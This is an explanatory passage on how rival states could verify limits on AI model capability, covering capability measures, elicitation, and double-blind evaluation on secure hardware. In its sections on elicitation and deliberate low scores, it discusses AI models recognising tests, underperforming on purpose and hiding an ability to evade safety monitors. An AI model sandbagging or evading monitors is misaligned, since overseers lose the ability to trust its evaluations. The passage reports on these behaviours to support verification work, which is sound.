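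Someone could also tamper with the components before they arrive. One remedy is for the inspector to supply n copies of the equipment and the host to take apart all but two. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance that doctored equipment escapes detection at 2/[n(n − 1)], or one in 45 for ten copies. That is right if cheating requires both remaining copies to be doctored, but a single doctored copy out of ten would be left intact one time in five.

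### Where the first warhead comes from

All these methods compare objects with each other. Marleau and colleagues point out that even if every object matched, they could all be empty containers. Someone has to establish by other means that the reference object is a real warhead.

The usual proposal is for inspectors to make a surprise visit to a missile base and pick a warhead at random to compare others against. A state that relies on its missiles to deter an attack is unlikely to put fakes on them. Both sides would then have to guard the chosen warhead and bring it to every inspection. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) instead describes measuring many warheads, including some the inspector has picked from deployed missiles. If at least some of the inspector's picks are real and all the warheads match, all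 are real.

Honest mistakes can also reveal secrets. If the object is slightly out of position, its edges show up in the image. If the beam runs for too short a time, part of the preload remains visible, and if it doesn't run at all, the inspector sees the entire preload. Errors too small to notice in one inspection could add up over many. In slides titled *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston (2015) suggest photographing the detectors without developing the film. The host would examine the detectors in private and release them if they were safe, and the inspector could use the photographs to check that nobody had altered the detectors. But Marleau and colleagues object that letting the host withhold results reduces the confidence that the random choice provides, because the inspector couldn't tell an accident from a failed attempt to cheat.

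Glaser and Goldston leave aside the question of undeclared warheads. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to confirm that another has dismantled warheads under an arms control agreement, so the evidence for these newer methods comes from simulations and laboratory tests on simple objects.

### Matching an AI model

A match shows that two objects are alike, which is enough for dismantling warheads. It doesn't show how large an explosion either would produce or whether either would work at all, and a capability limit depends on facts like these.

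AI models are easier to match than warheads in one respect, because two copies of a model's weights can be compared exactly, without noise or misalignment. In the cyber example, this could help the testers confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. Picking a system at random could also help, if the developer had to make all its declared systems available before learning which one the testers would pick.

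The hard part is finding the reference. A warhead on a missile is probably real because the state depends on it. The state probably also depends on a model in daily use, but this doesn't show whether the model would score 50 or 70 on the cyber test. Someone still has to test it, and if it underperformed on purpose, every exact copy would match a reference with a misleading score. A mismatch wouldn't prove a violation either, because developers often update their models, and an update might raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

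## What would a limit on an AI model's capability measure?

The Security Council could limit the range of Iraq's missiles to 150 kilometres because everyone agrees on what a kilometre is, but there is no such unit for the capability of AI models. Even if inspectors can confirm that two copies of a model are identical, the parties still need a number for how capable the model is and an agreed way to obtain it.

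The four main candidates are how well a model predicts text, its combined score on many tests, the length of the tasks it can finish, and its score on a test of one dangerous skill. In late 2026, two leading developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), publicly debated the first of these.

### How well a model predicts text

The training of a language model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen before. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

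loss = the average of −ln p over all tokens

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Better models have lower losses. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 2 in this example.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so developers should track progress in prediction. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), developers wouldn't cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.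 Then they would set the next limit.

Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's models on a set of the company's internal code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Current models are below 0.8, which he links to large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics. When OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems began appearing one after another. He expects equally important abilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know which ones, and perhaps nobody is testing for them yet. This is a good argument for limiting loss, because a test of a specific skill can't detect other skills that nobody thought to test for.

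The next window may be close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. At the new rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. But Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI measured the loss on a fairly small amount of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

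The disclosure involved the same trade-off that states face. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent.

He also names several weaknesses of the measure. Each company measures loss on its own data, so outsiders can't compare the results directly. People can't infer from the loss which tasks a model can do. Loss also has a floor, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. If it were 0.65, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than half of the avoidable error, but if it were 0.30, the same fall would remove only about an eighth. The most serious weakness is that a developer can make a model much more capable after pretraining without lowering its loss.

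### Models with the same loss and different abilities

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. This is how models learn to solve scientific problems, write code and reason at length before answering. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built around pretraining would work poorly as developers shift toward reinforcement learning.

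Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He compared several models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures in the middle columns below. The last column adds the public version of the index, from *ECI frontier trend* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

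| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public index (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
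| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |

(The losses of the OpenAI and Claude models aren't comparable with each other. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 12 points below o3. A rule against models with a loss below 0.88 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

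The Chinese developer DeepSeek provides an even clearer example. Its V3 and R1 models started from the same pretrained model, so they had the same pretraining loss. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, at 139.7. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, while the public index rose from 126 to 153. A cap on loss would have permitted nearly all of that progress.

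Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". This matters for a treaty because a state worried about its rival's models needs an upper bound.

Kaplan also worries that a cap would give laboratories an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways of training (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

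The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had made some of the same criticisms two days earlier but reached a more favourable conclusion. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) raises three main problems.

1. Developers could manipulate the number. A company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss on that text would be infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but subtler ones would be harder to spot.
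2. Unused knowledge would build up. Companies would keep finding better training methods while the cap stopped them from using these in full. If the methods leaked, or a company broke the agreement, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the cap.
3. Pretrained models may already be good enough. It seems plausible to Larsen and colleagues that later training alone could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the cap.

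They still support the proposal, because even a temporary delay provides more time and companies could improve the standard later. They would prefer to limit progress in training methods too. They also want a third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's post doesn't provide for.

Kaplan and the AI Futures Project agree that loss does not capture the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think this makes the proposal incomplete, while Kaplan thinks a cap on pretraining alone could steer developers towards something more dangerous. An incomplete limit may still be better than none for companies that want to slow down together. It would be much less useful to two rival states, since each would expect the other to put its effort into whatever the treaty left out.

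A common data set would make losses easier to compare, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make one without much trouble. But developers also use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 100 and its tokenizer cuts the passage into 125 tokens, so the loss per token is 0.80. If another tokenizer cuts the same passage into 110 tokens and the total loss stays the same, the loss per token rises to 0.91, though the model is no worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this problem, but a developer could still train a model to predict the test text badly. To catch that, Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training algorithms and data, which are among the secrets a state would most want to protect.

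### Combined scores

A combined index measures the finished model, so it includes the effects of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index built from nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The method comes from the design of school examinations. Each model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is

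score = 1/(1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. With a equal to 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and one that is two units above it should score 88%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's version, explains, the method can estimate a model's capability from any subset of the benchmarks.

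This makes the index the easiest of the four measures to compare across developers, and the public version covers American, Chinese and European models. However, the estimates are too imprecise for a sharp legal threshold. If a treaty banned models scoring above 150, nobody could say with confidence whether GPT-5.1 was legal, because Epoch AI puts its score at 149.6, with an interval from 148.6 to 150.8. The interval for the Chinese model Qwen3-Max is wider, from 140.5 to 157.8. The interval for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is 6.4 points wide, which equals more than five months of progress at the 14 points a year the best models have been gaining.

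The choice of tests also affects the result. Anthropic's version of the index includes internal tests that outsiders can't run, and it scores o3 about two points higher than the public version does. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The size of a point depends on the assumptions in the statistical model behind the index.

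A general index could also miss the capability that the treaty is about. A model might become much better at breaking into computers while its average hardly moved, because cyber tests make up only part of the index. A developer could even keep the average down by neglecting harmless subjects such as school mathematics. Conversely, a model could exceed the limit by improving at school chemistry.

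### The length of tasks

METR's "time horizon" measures a model's capability in hours, which are easier to understand than index points. It is the time a skilled person takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The evaluators time people on a set of tasks, let the model try the same tasks, and fit a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer.

KIberblick reports METR's November 2026 estimate that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the length would grow tenfold in a year. A limit that took two years to negotiate could be out of date by a factor of 100 when it came into force.

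The 50% figure can also be misleading, because an attacker who can try many times doesn't need a reliable model. Suppose a model has a time horizon of eight hours, and each doubling of task length multiplies its odds of success by 0.55 (an invented figure, but any such curve follows the same general pattern). It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about an hour and a half, and 10% of the time on tasks of about 100 hours. Two models with the same time horizon could pose quite different risks if their success rates fall at different speeds as tasks get longer.

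Time horizons compare well across developers if the evaluators use the same tasks and give each model suitable tools. But they depend on which tasks the evaluators chose and which skilled people they timed. Someone who has attacked a certain type of network before might need two hours for a job that takes another expert two days. Long tasks are also a lot of work to create, because somebody has to spend a week on a week-long task to time it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

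The index and the time horizon broadly agree. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best index score grew nearly twice as fast from April 2024, and that METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. This is some evidence that both measures track something real. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* cautions that people design benchmarks with current models in mind, so a shared flaw could produce the same acceleration in both.

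### Tests of one dangerous skill

The remaining option is to test the skill that worries the parties. Of the four measures, this is the only one that wouldn't restrict a model for being good at something else. Several AI companies already use it in their safety policies, with thresholds such as whether a model would substantially help someone trying to make a biological weapon. The agreement between two states on cyber skills, with its limit of 60 tasks out of 100, works the same way.

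Developers' scores on a test like this are comparable if everyone uses the same tasks, tools and time limits, but they are subject to chance. If the 100 tasks are a random sample from a large collection, a model that can solve 55% of the whole collection would score above 60 about 13% of the time and appear to break the treaty. A model that can solve 65% would score 60 or less about 17% of the time and appear to comply. With 1,000 tasks both errors would be rare, but the testers would need ten times as many tasks that nobody had seen before.

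The tasks would also become outdated as software makers fix old flaws and attackers move on to new ones. A test written in 2026 would measure a somewhat obsolete skill by 2028. Updating the tasks would change what a score of 60 means, and each side would suspect the other of wanting easier or harder tasks for its own benefit.

A reasonable agreement might therefore use more than one measure. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants developers to track a general capability score, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures describe the company more than any one model. They could warn of rapid progress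 but wouldn't show whether a given model was below a limit.

### What 300 failures prove

A treaty might also ban a capability altogether, such as breaking into a certain type of control system without human help. The testers would have to show that a model can't do it. Suppose the model tries 300 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is r and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − r)<sup>300</sup>. That chance falls below 5% when r is above about 1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%.

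This sounds reassuring, but 1% is a lot if attempts are cheap. A user who made 200 attempts at that rate would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 87%

The true rate might be far lower, or zero. But to bring this worst case down from 87% to 2%, the testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success, which would be very expensive for a task that takes a model several hours. Even then, the 2% would apply only to one user making 200 attempts, whereas a state could make millions.

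The calculation also applies only to the conditions of the test. If all 300 attempts failed using the same badly worded instructions, the model could still succeed 50% of the time with better ones. More attempts reduce the error from chance but not the error from a poor set-up, just as averaging more seismic readings couldn't correct the wrong assumption about Soviet rock.

### Getting the best out of a model

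The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers can get a model to do and what someone else could get it to do. It can be large when testers have little time or access. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the model of that name, the author suspected that the British government's AI testers had received only shallow access, and noted that Google DeepMind, by contrast, let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Users with much more time, and with techniques that didn't exist yet, might bring out dangerous abilities that testers with shallow access had missed. The gap can also be large when a model is trained to refuse harmful requests. Such a model may score zero on a test of cyberattacks because it refuses to try, even if it could succeed.

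Even a perfect test can't cover techniques developed after it. Some of these improve a model without new training, such as connecting it to a program that scans networks, letting several copies check each other's work, or giving it longer to reason. OpenAI offers "Pro" versions of some models that use more computation for each answer. Epoch AI lists five of these alongside the ordinary versions, and the Pro version scored higher each time, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. Most of these differences are small compared with the margin of error, but it is unlikely that all five would favor the Pro version by chance. The largest difference, for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, equals more than two months of progress at the recent rate.

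Further training can add more. DeepSeek's R1 scored 6.6 points above V3, and an updated R1 in May 2025 reached 142.0, almost nine points above V3. An inspector who tested V3 in December 2024 could have correctly declared it safely below a limit of 140, but five months later a model built on the same pretrained model would have exceeded that limit.

Saturated tests cause a different problem. Once a model solves nearly every question, its score can hardly rise even if its ability does. In the formula for the index, with a equal to 1, a model four units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 98% and one five units above it should score 99%. On a test with 100 questions, that is a difference of one question, which is too small to distinguish the two models. Saturation doesn't matter much for a limit of 60 as long as models stay near it. But the parties would need a harder test to measure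 how far beyond 60 a model had gone, or to allow a higher level later. Lorica notes that many benchmarks have already become obsolete, while loss has held up well. Pachocki preferred loss partly for this reason.

### When someone wants a low score

Testers may have to overcome more than ignorance, because the developer, or the model itself, may be holding back on purpose. Some models can recognise a test, which matters a great deal if training has taught a model that high scores on dangerous skills lead to restrictions, or if its developer wants it to hold back. It matters less when a model has no reason to behave differently in a test.

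Testers can't tell from low scores how often this happens, because a model that underperforms successfully looks like one that lacks the ability. They can look for inconsistencies, such as a model that fails easy tasks but solves harder ones that need the same skill. They can also make tests resemble ordinary work, though the more closely a test resembles a real attack, the harder it is to run safely. More directly, they can train the model a little further to bring out abilities that its developer has hidden, as Larsen and colleagues recommend for auditing loss. If a small amount of training on similar tasks raises the score sharply, the model probably had most of the skill already. This is probably the best check available, but testers need a copy of the model that they can change, and the developer won't want to hand one over.

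The method can also produce false alarms, because enough training will teach a model things it couldn't do before. The parties would therefore have to agree in advance on how much training counts as bringing out an existing skill. One of the tests Kaplan wants is for the ability to evade safety monitors, but a model with that ability might also be able to hide it from the testers.

### Why a missile test settles more

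A missile flight also gives only a lower bound, since the owner can load less fuel. But physics supplies an upper bound. The top speed of a single-stage rocket, ignoring gravity and air resistance, is

exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel/mass without fuel)

A missile with an exhaust speed of 2,800 metres per second that is five times as heavy full of fuel as it is empty can reach at most about 4,500 metres per second, however skilful its operators are. This top speed limits its range. An analyst who knows a few physical quantities can therefore work out limits on a missile's speed and range without seeing it fly.

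AI has nothing comparable, because no accepted theory lets researchers use a model's size, loss or test scores to calculate a maximum for its skill at breaking into computers. They can forecast a model's loss fairly well before they train it, but Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear as the loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68.

A missile's capability also changes more slowly than an AI model's. Engineers have to rebuild a missile to give it a much longer range, and a cautious general would want to flight-test it again. An AI model can become more capable overnight because somebody wrote better instructions for it, without the state doing anything a rival could observe.

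The parties could allow for this by setting the limit below the level they fear and repeating the test every few months. If they feared a score of 60 and expected new techniques to add ten points between tests, they could set the limit at 50. But it is hard to choose the right margin. Past gains on the index ranged from a few tenths of a point, for some of the Pro versions, to about 20 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3. An inspector who tested GPT-4o in May 2024 could not have calculated how large the gain would be.

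## How could one state test another's model without obtaining it?

Testers need a copy of a model to train it further and find out whether its test scores understate its abilities. In the cyber example, state B owns the model and won't give a copy to state A, which wants to test it. A won't show B its 100 tasks either, so an ordinary test would require one of them to give up its secret.

Outsiders usually test a company's model through the developer's own interface, much as customers do. This keeps the weights with the developer but lets the developer read every question, so testers rely on contracts and promises not to keep records. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) argues that these may not be enough even between partners, because questions can get into training data by accident. It cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

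Under a capability limit, B could also use the questions to train its model to fail the test. For this reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for adding secure processors to AI chips, stresses keeping the questions secret. B could instead connect a weaker model to the interface.

If B gave A the weights instead, A could test the model in private, but A could also keep the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside tester the weights of a leading model just to keep the tester's questions secret.

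### A test inside a sealed machine

Both the model and the test questions could stay secret if the test ran inside a computer that neither side could look into. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that hides data from the machine's operator and can attest which program it ran. The manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's digital signature. When the protected area starts up, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts the area's memory, so an operator who reads it sees gibberish.

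The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. This makes a hash useful as a cryptographic commitment. If B publishes the hash of its weights before the test, it can't later claim to have submitted a different model. (Data that a rival could guess needs a long random number added first. Otherwise a rival could hash every score from 0 to 100 and see which one matches.)

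The procedure below combines the one Trask and colleagues used with the one that *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) proposes for treaties.

| Step | What it protects | Whom each side has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. B commits to its weights and the code that runs them. A commits to its questions and the scoring program. | Neither side can swap anything later. | Nobody, if the hash is sound |
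| 2. Each side reads the program that will handle both secrets. | The program can't pass the weights to A or the questions to B. | Its own experts, who have to spot any trick |
| 3. The chip signs a hash of its software, and each side checks it. | Nobody can run a different program. | The chip's manufacturer |
| 4. B sends the weights and A sends the questions, both encrypted. | The machine's operator can't read either. | The manufacturer and whoever can physically reach the machine |
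| 5. The program runs, releases "pass" or "fail" and erases the rest. | A doesn't see the exact score, and B doesn't see the questions. | The manufacturer, the people near the machine and the experts who read the program |
| 6. Inspectors compare the model in B's data centres with the commitment. | B can't submit a weak model and use a strong one. | Whoever made and guards the hardware in those data centres |

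Letting both states read the whole program is hard, because the code that runs an AI model contains trade secrets, and the scoring code may contain some of the tester's. This problem doesn't arise in the textbook example of such a calculation, in which two millionaires find out who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both can read the whole program because it only compares two numbers.

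Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and that none of these can send data out. The other side then knows that the hidden code can't transmit data, but doesn't learn what it calculates.

Each side also has to know that the signed hash belongs to the code it read. Ideally, anyone can compile the published source code into the same program, bit for bit, and compare the hashes. Each side sends the chip a fresh random number to include in its signed report, so the operator can't reuse an old report.

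Having to trust the chip manufacturer is a bigger problem for states than for companies. Trask and colleagues write that the protection holds unless the manufacturer and the data centre's owner work together against the user. A company might reasonably think this unlikely. But Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so China would have to believe that the US government hadn't obtained their secret keys. The United States would have the same worry about a test on Chinese chips.

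For the last step, Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in protected hardware both during the test and in everyday use. The chips could sign a hash of the model each time, and inspectors could check that the hashes match. Even a trivial update to the model completely changes its hash, so Scher and Thiergart also discuss secure records of every change. These could show that the model in use is the tested model with only limited alterations. The parties would still have to agree on how much alteration is harmless.

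### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

In 2024, the British government's AI Safety Institute, the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined rehearsed a test of this kind, using public stand-ins for the secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the rehearsal. The model was GPT-2, which has at most 1.5 billion weights, and the test was five rows from a set of biology questions. They ran it on an Nvidia H100, a chip for AI work, in Microsoft's cloud. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest, about 96% of the time, agreeing on what to run.

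Two years later, two organisations tried the method with real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced their tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google DeepMind model. AVERI, an independent institute, used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the model's responses.

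The model ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google hasn't published the model's size, but at one byte per weight, it can have at most about 80 billion weights. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, citing a 2023 Nvidia article. As in 2024, the work mainly took people's time, especially for legal agreements and code review. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on tests that protect both developers and the owners of sensitive data.

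The pilots worked, but they relied heavily on trust in Google, which had developed the model, owned the data centre, and ran the service that signed and verified the report of what software was running. The testers also couldn't inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits, which seems reasonable between partners, but a rival state probably wouldn't.

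The AVERI pilot also didn't hide the model's performance, because AVERI's staff decrypted the model's responses and graded them. If A tested B's cyber model this way, A would see which attacks the model could carry out.

Leading models are much bigger than any used in these pilots. Storing a trillion weights at one byte each would take at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the calculations would need more memory. Scher and Thiergart reported in November 2024 that the H100's protection worked only with a single chip. Harack and colleagues expected newer Nvidia chips to encrypt the fast connections between chips too, but Trask and colleagues still describe clusters of many machines as the next milestone. Connecting more chips also creates new leaks. The 2024 pilot team warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal facts about the model.

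*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that if secure chips stay scarce, states could save them for testing finished models instead of using them to monitor entire training runs.

### Why the location of the machine matters

Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken this kind of protection, including Intel's version, which the Google pilot used. SecurityWeek reports that one attack worked on the latest protected environments from Intel and AMD and also defeated the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to stop attackers with physical access, and Intel (2025) repeated this in a statement that October.

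This may be an acceptable risk for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company. In a treaty test, however, the machine has to be on some state's territory, and that state can have its best engineers work on it for as long as it likes. Harack and colleagues assume that a capable state with unrestricted access can defeat any protection built into hardware. In 2026, the *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work by MIRI, the research institute that published the work, still warned that existing AI chips might not withstand a well-resourced state.

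Harack and colleagues therefore propose a data centre in a neutral country, which A and B would build, inspect and guard together. Nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. B's model could arrive encrypted with two keys, one from each side, so that neither side could decrypt a stolen copy alone. Each side might keep the right to destroy the data centre's memory at any time, in case someone attacked the building.

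So far this is only a proposal. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. For example, cutting the building off from all networks would make leaks less likely, but it would also make it harder to send out readings from the cameras and sensors monitoring it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest starting with small "trusted clusters" of computers that both sides can physically secure.

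The parties must still trust the chips in a shared building, because nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They could buy more chips than they need and take some apart at random, as inspectors might do with spare copies of their warhead-measuring equipment. This would probably catch a flaw that many of the chips share, but miss a flaw in a single chip. A hidden flaw is also less useful when both sides control every cable that leaves the building.

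It would make sense to use protected chips inside the shared data centre, so that a cheat would have to defeat both safeguards. Harack and colleagues give an example in which a cheat has a 20% chance of defeating one safeguard and a 5% chance of defeating another. If the safeguards are independent, the chance of defeating both is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. The chance is higher if the same trick, such as bribing someone who services the chips and has a key to the building, works on both.

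| | Developer's own interface | Protected chips in one side's data centre | Data centre that both sides guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who might read the questions?** | The developer | Whoever can break the hardware, especially its host | Someone who gets past both sides' guards |
| **Who might copy the weights?** | Nobody directly, though many answers can help a rival imitate the model | The tester, if the program or hardware has a flaw | Someone who gets past both sides' guards |
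| **Could the developer submit a weaker model?** | Easily | Yes, unless inspectors can match it to the model in use | Yes, unless inspectors can match it to the model in use |
| **What can testers try?** | Mostly prompts and tools | Whatever the approved program allows | Almost anything, if both sides agree |
| **Status in 2026** | Common | Pilots on one chip | Proposal |

### What a pass or a fail reveals

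Suppose that everything works and A learns only whether B's model passed. This answer carries at most one bit of information on average, and it carries a full bit only if A considered both outcomes equally likely. If A was already 90% sure that B would pass, the average is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

This protects the weights very strongly. A model with 80 billion one-byte weights contains 640 billion bits. Even if A secretly rigged the scoring program to leak one bit of the weights in each answer, and got an answer every hour, copying the model would take about 73 million years.

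Performance takes far fewer bits to describe, so A can find a score to within one percentage point from seven answers if it may change the threshold each time. Suppose B's model can solve 43% of a very large collection of tasks. A asks whether the rate is above 50% (no), 25% (yes), 37.5% (yes), 43.75% (no), 40.63% (yes), 42.19% (yes) and 42.97% (yes). Each answer halves the possible range, so A now knows that the rate is between 42.97% and 43.75%, 1/128 of the original range.

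A fixed threshold prevents this search, but the parties also need to limit the number of tests. If each test draws 100 new tasks, a model that can solve 55% of the collection will exceed the threshold and fail about 13% of the time by chance, while one that can solve 50% will fail only about 2% of the time. After a hundred tests, A could easily tell the two models apart by counting failures. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests running automated tests at regular intervals during training. This would show how a model's abilities developed, but each test would reveal another result.

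A could also keep the threshold and change the questions. One test might contain only attacks on power stations and the next only attacks on banks, and the results would gradually show where B's model was weak. Harack and colleagues give a military example, in which the testers secretly check whether the other side's AI can recognise a particular camouflage pattern. B can't easily object to questions it isn't allowed to read. As one remedy, they discuss randomly replacing part of the secret test with questions that both sides wrote together. If the results change sharply, the secret questions may not be measuring what A said they would.

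B can learn from the verdicts too. It could submit many slightly different versions of its model to work out what the test covers, or keep trying until one version passed. Something similar has happened in public testing. Trask and colleagues cite a study which found that one leading laboratory had tried 27 private versions of its models on a popular ranking site and then published the best one. Under a capability limit, B would instead look for the version that scored lowest.

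The program can also release information by accident. A score with ten decimal places could carry a hidden message, and so could the exact time the result appears, so the parties should round the result and fix its release time. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) warn that even restricted outputs may reveal more than intended. Their prototype records everything that leaves the protected area so that the data's owner can inspect it afterwards. On an H100, this slowed an AI agent's work by about 0.5%. They assume that the operator won't use hidden codes, because the records could later expose the operator and damage its reputation, but a hostile state might take that risk.

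None of these precautions stop the verdict itself from revealing information. If B's model fails by scoring above 60, A learns that B has a powerful way of attacking computer networks, and A will probably start repairing its own networks. B may have built the model innocently and only wanted to know whether it was legal. B can reduce this risk by testing its models privately first and submitting only those that score well below the limit, but it can't be certain of the result because it doesn't know A's questions. If B refuses to submit a model at all, A will probably assume that the model would fail.

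### Testers need room to experiment

The safest test is a fixed program that both sides have read and that releases one bit. But to elicit a model's abilities well, testers have to try something, look at what the model did and then try something else. Scher and Thiergart note that effective tests may need further training or access to the model's internal workings. In the sealed procedure, each new test needs another round of code review, and the testers learn more about the model from every response they read.

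The parties could have the program run the experiments. It might try thousands of prompts, train a copy of the model on similar tasks with a fixed amount of computation, record the best score and then erase the copy. This would probably catch simple forms of underperformance. But B would have to approve the program, and if B could read it closely enough to be sure it was safe, B could also train its model to resist those particular methods.

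Cyber tests raise an extra difficulty because attackers use the internet. Harack and colleagues say their scheme alone can't verify computations that involve outside tools, since the model could send data out or bring data in. The testers would have to build a practice network inside the sealed machine. B's own hackers wouldn't be confined to that network, so the test might understate what they could do with the model.

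Human testers could also work freely inside the shared data centre and report only one bit for each judgement. They can follow hunches, but their memories can't be erased afterwards, so Harack and colleagues suggest banning them from working for any government or major AI company for some years. In extreme cases, the testers might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

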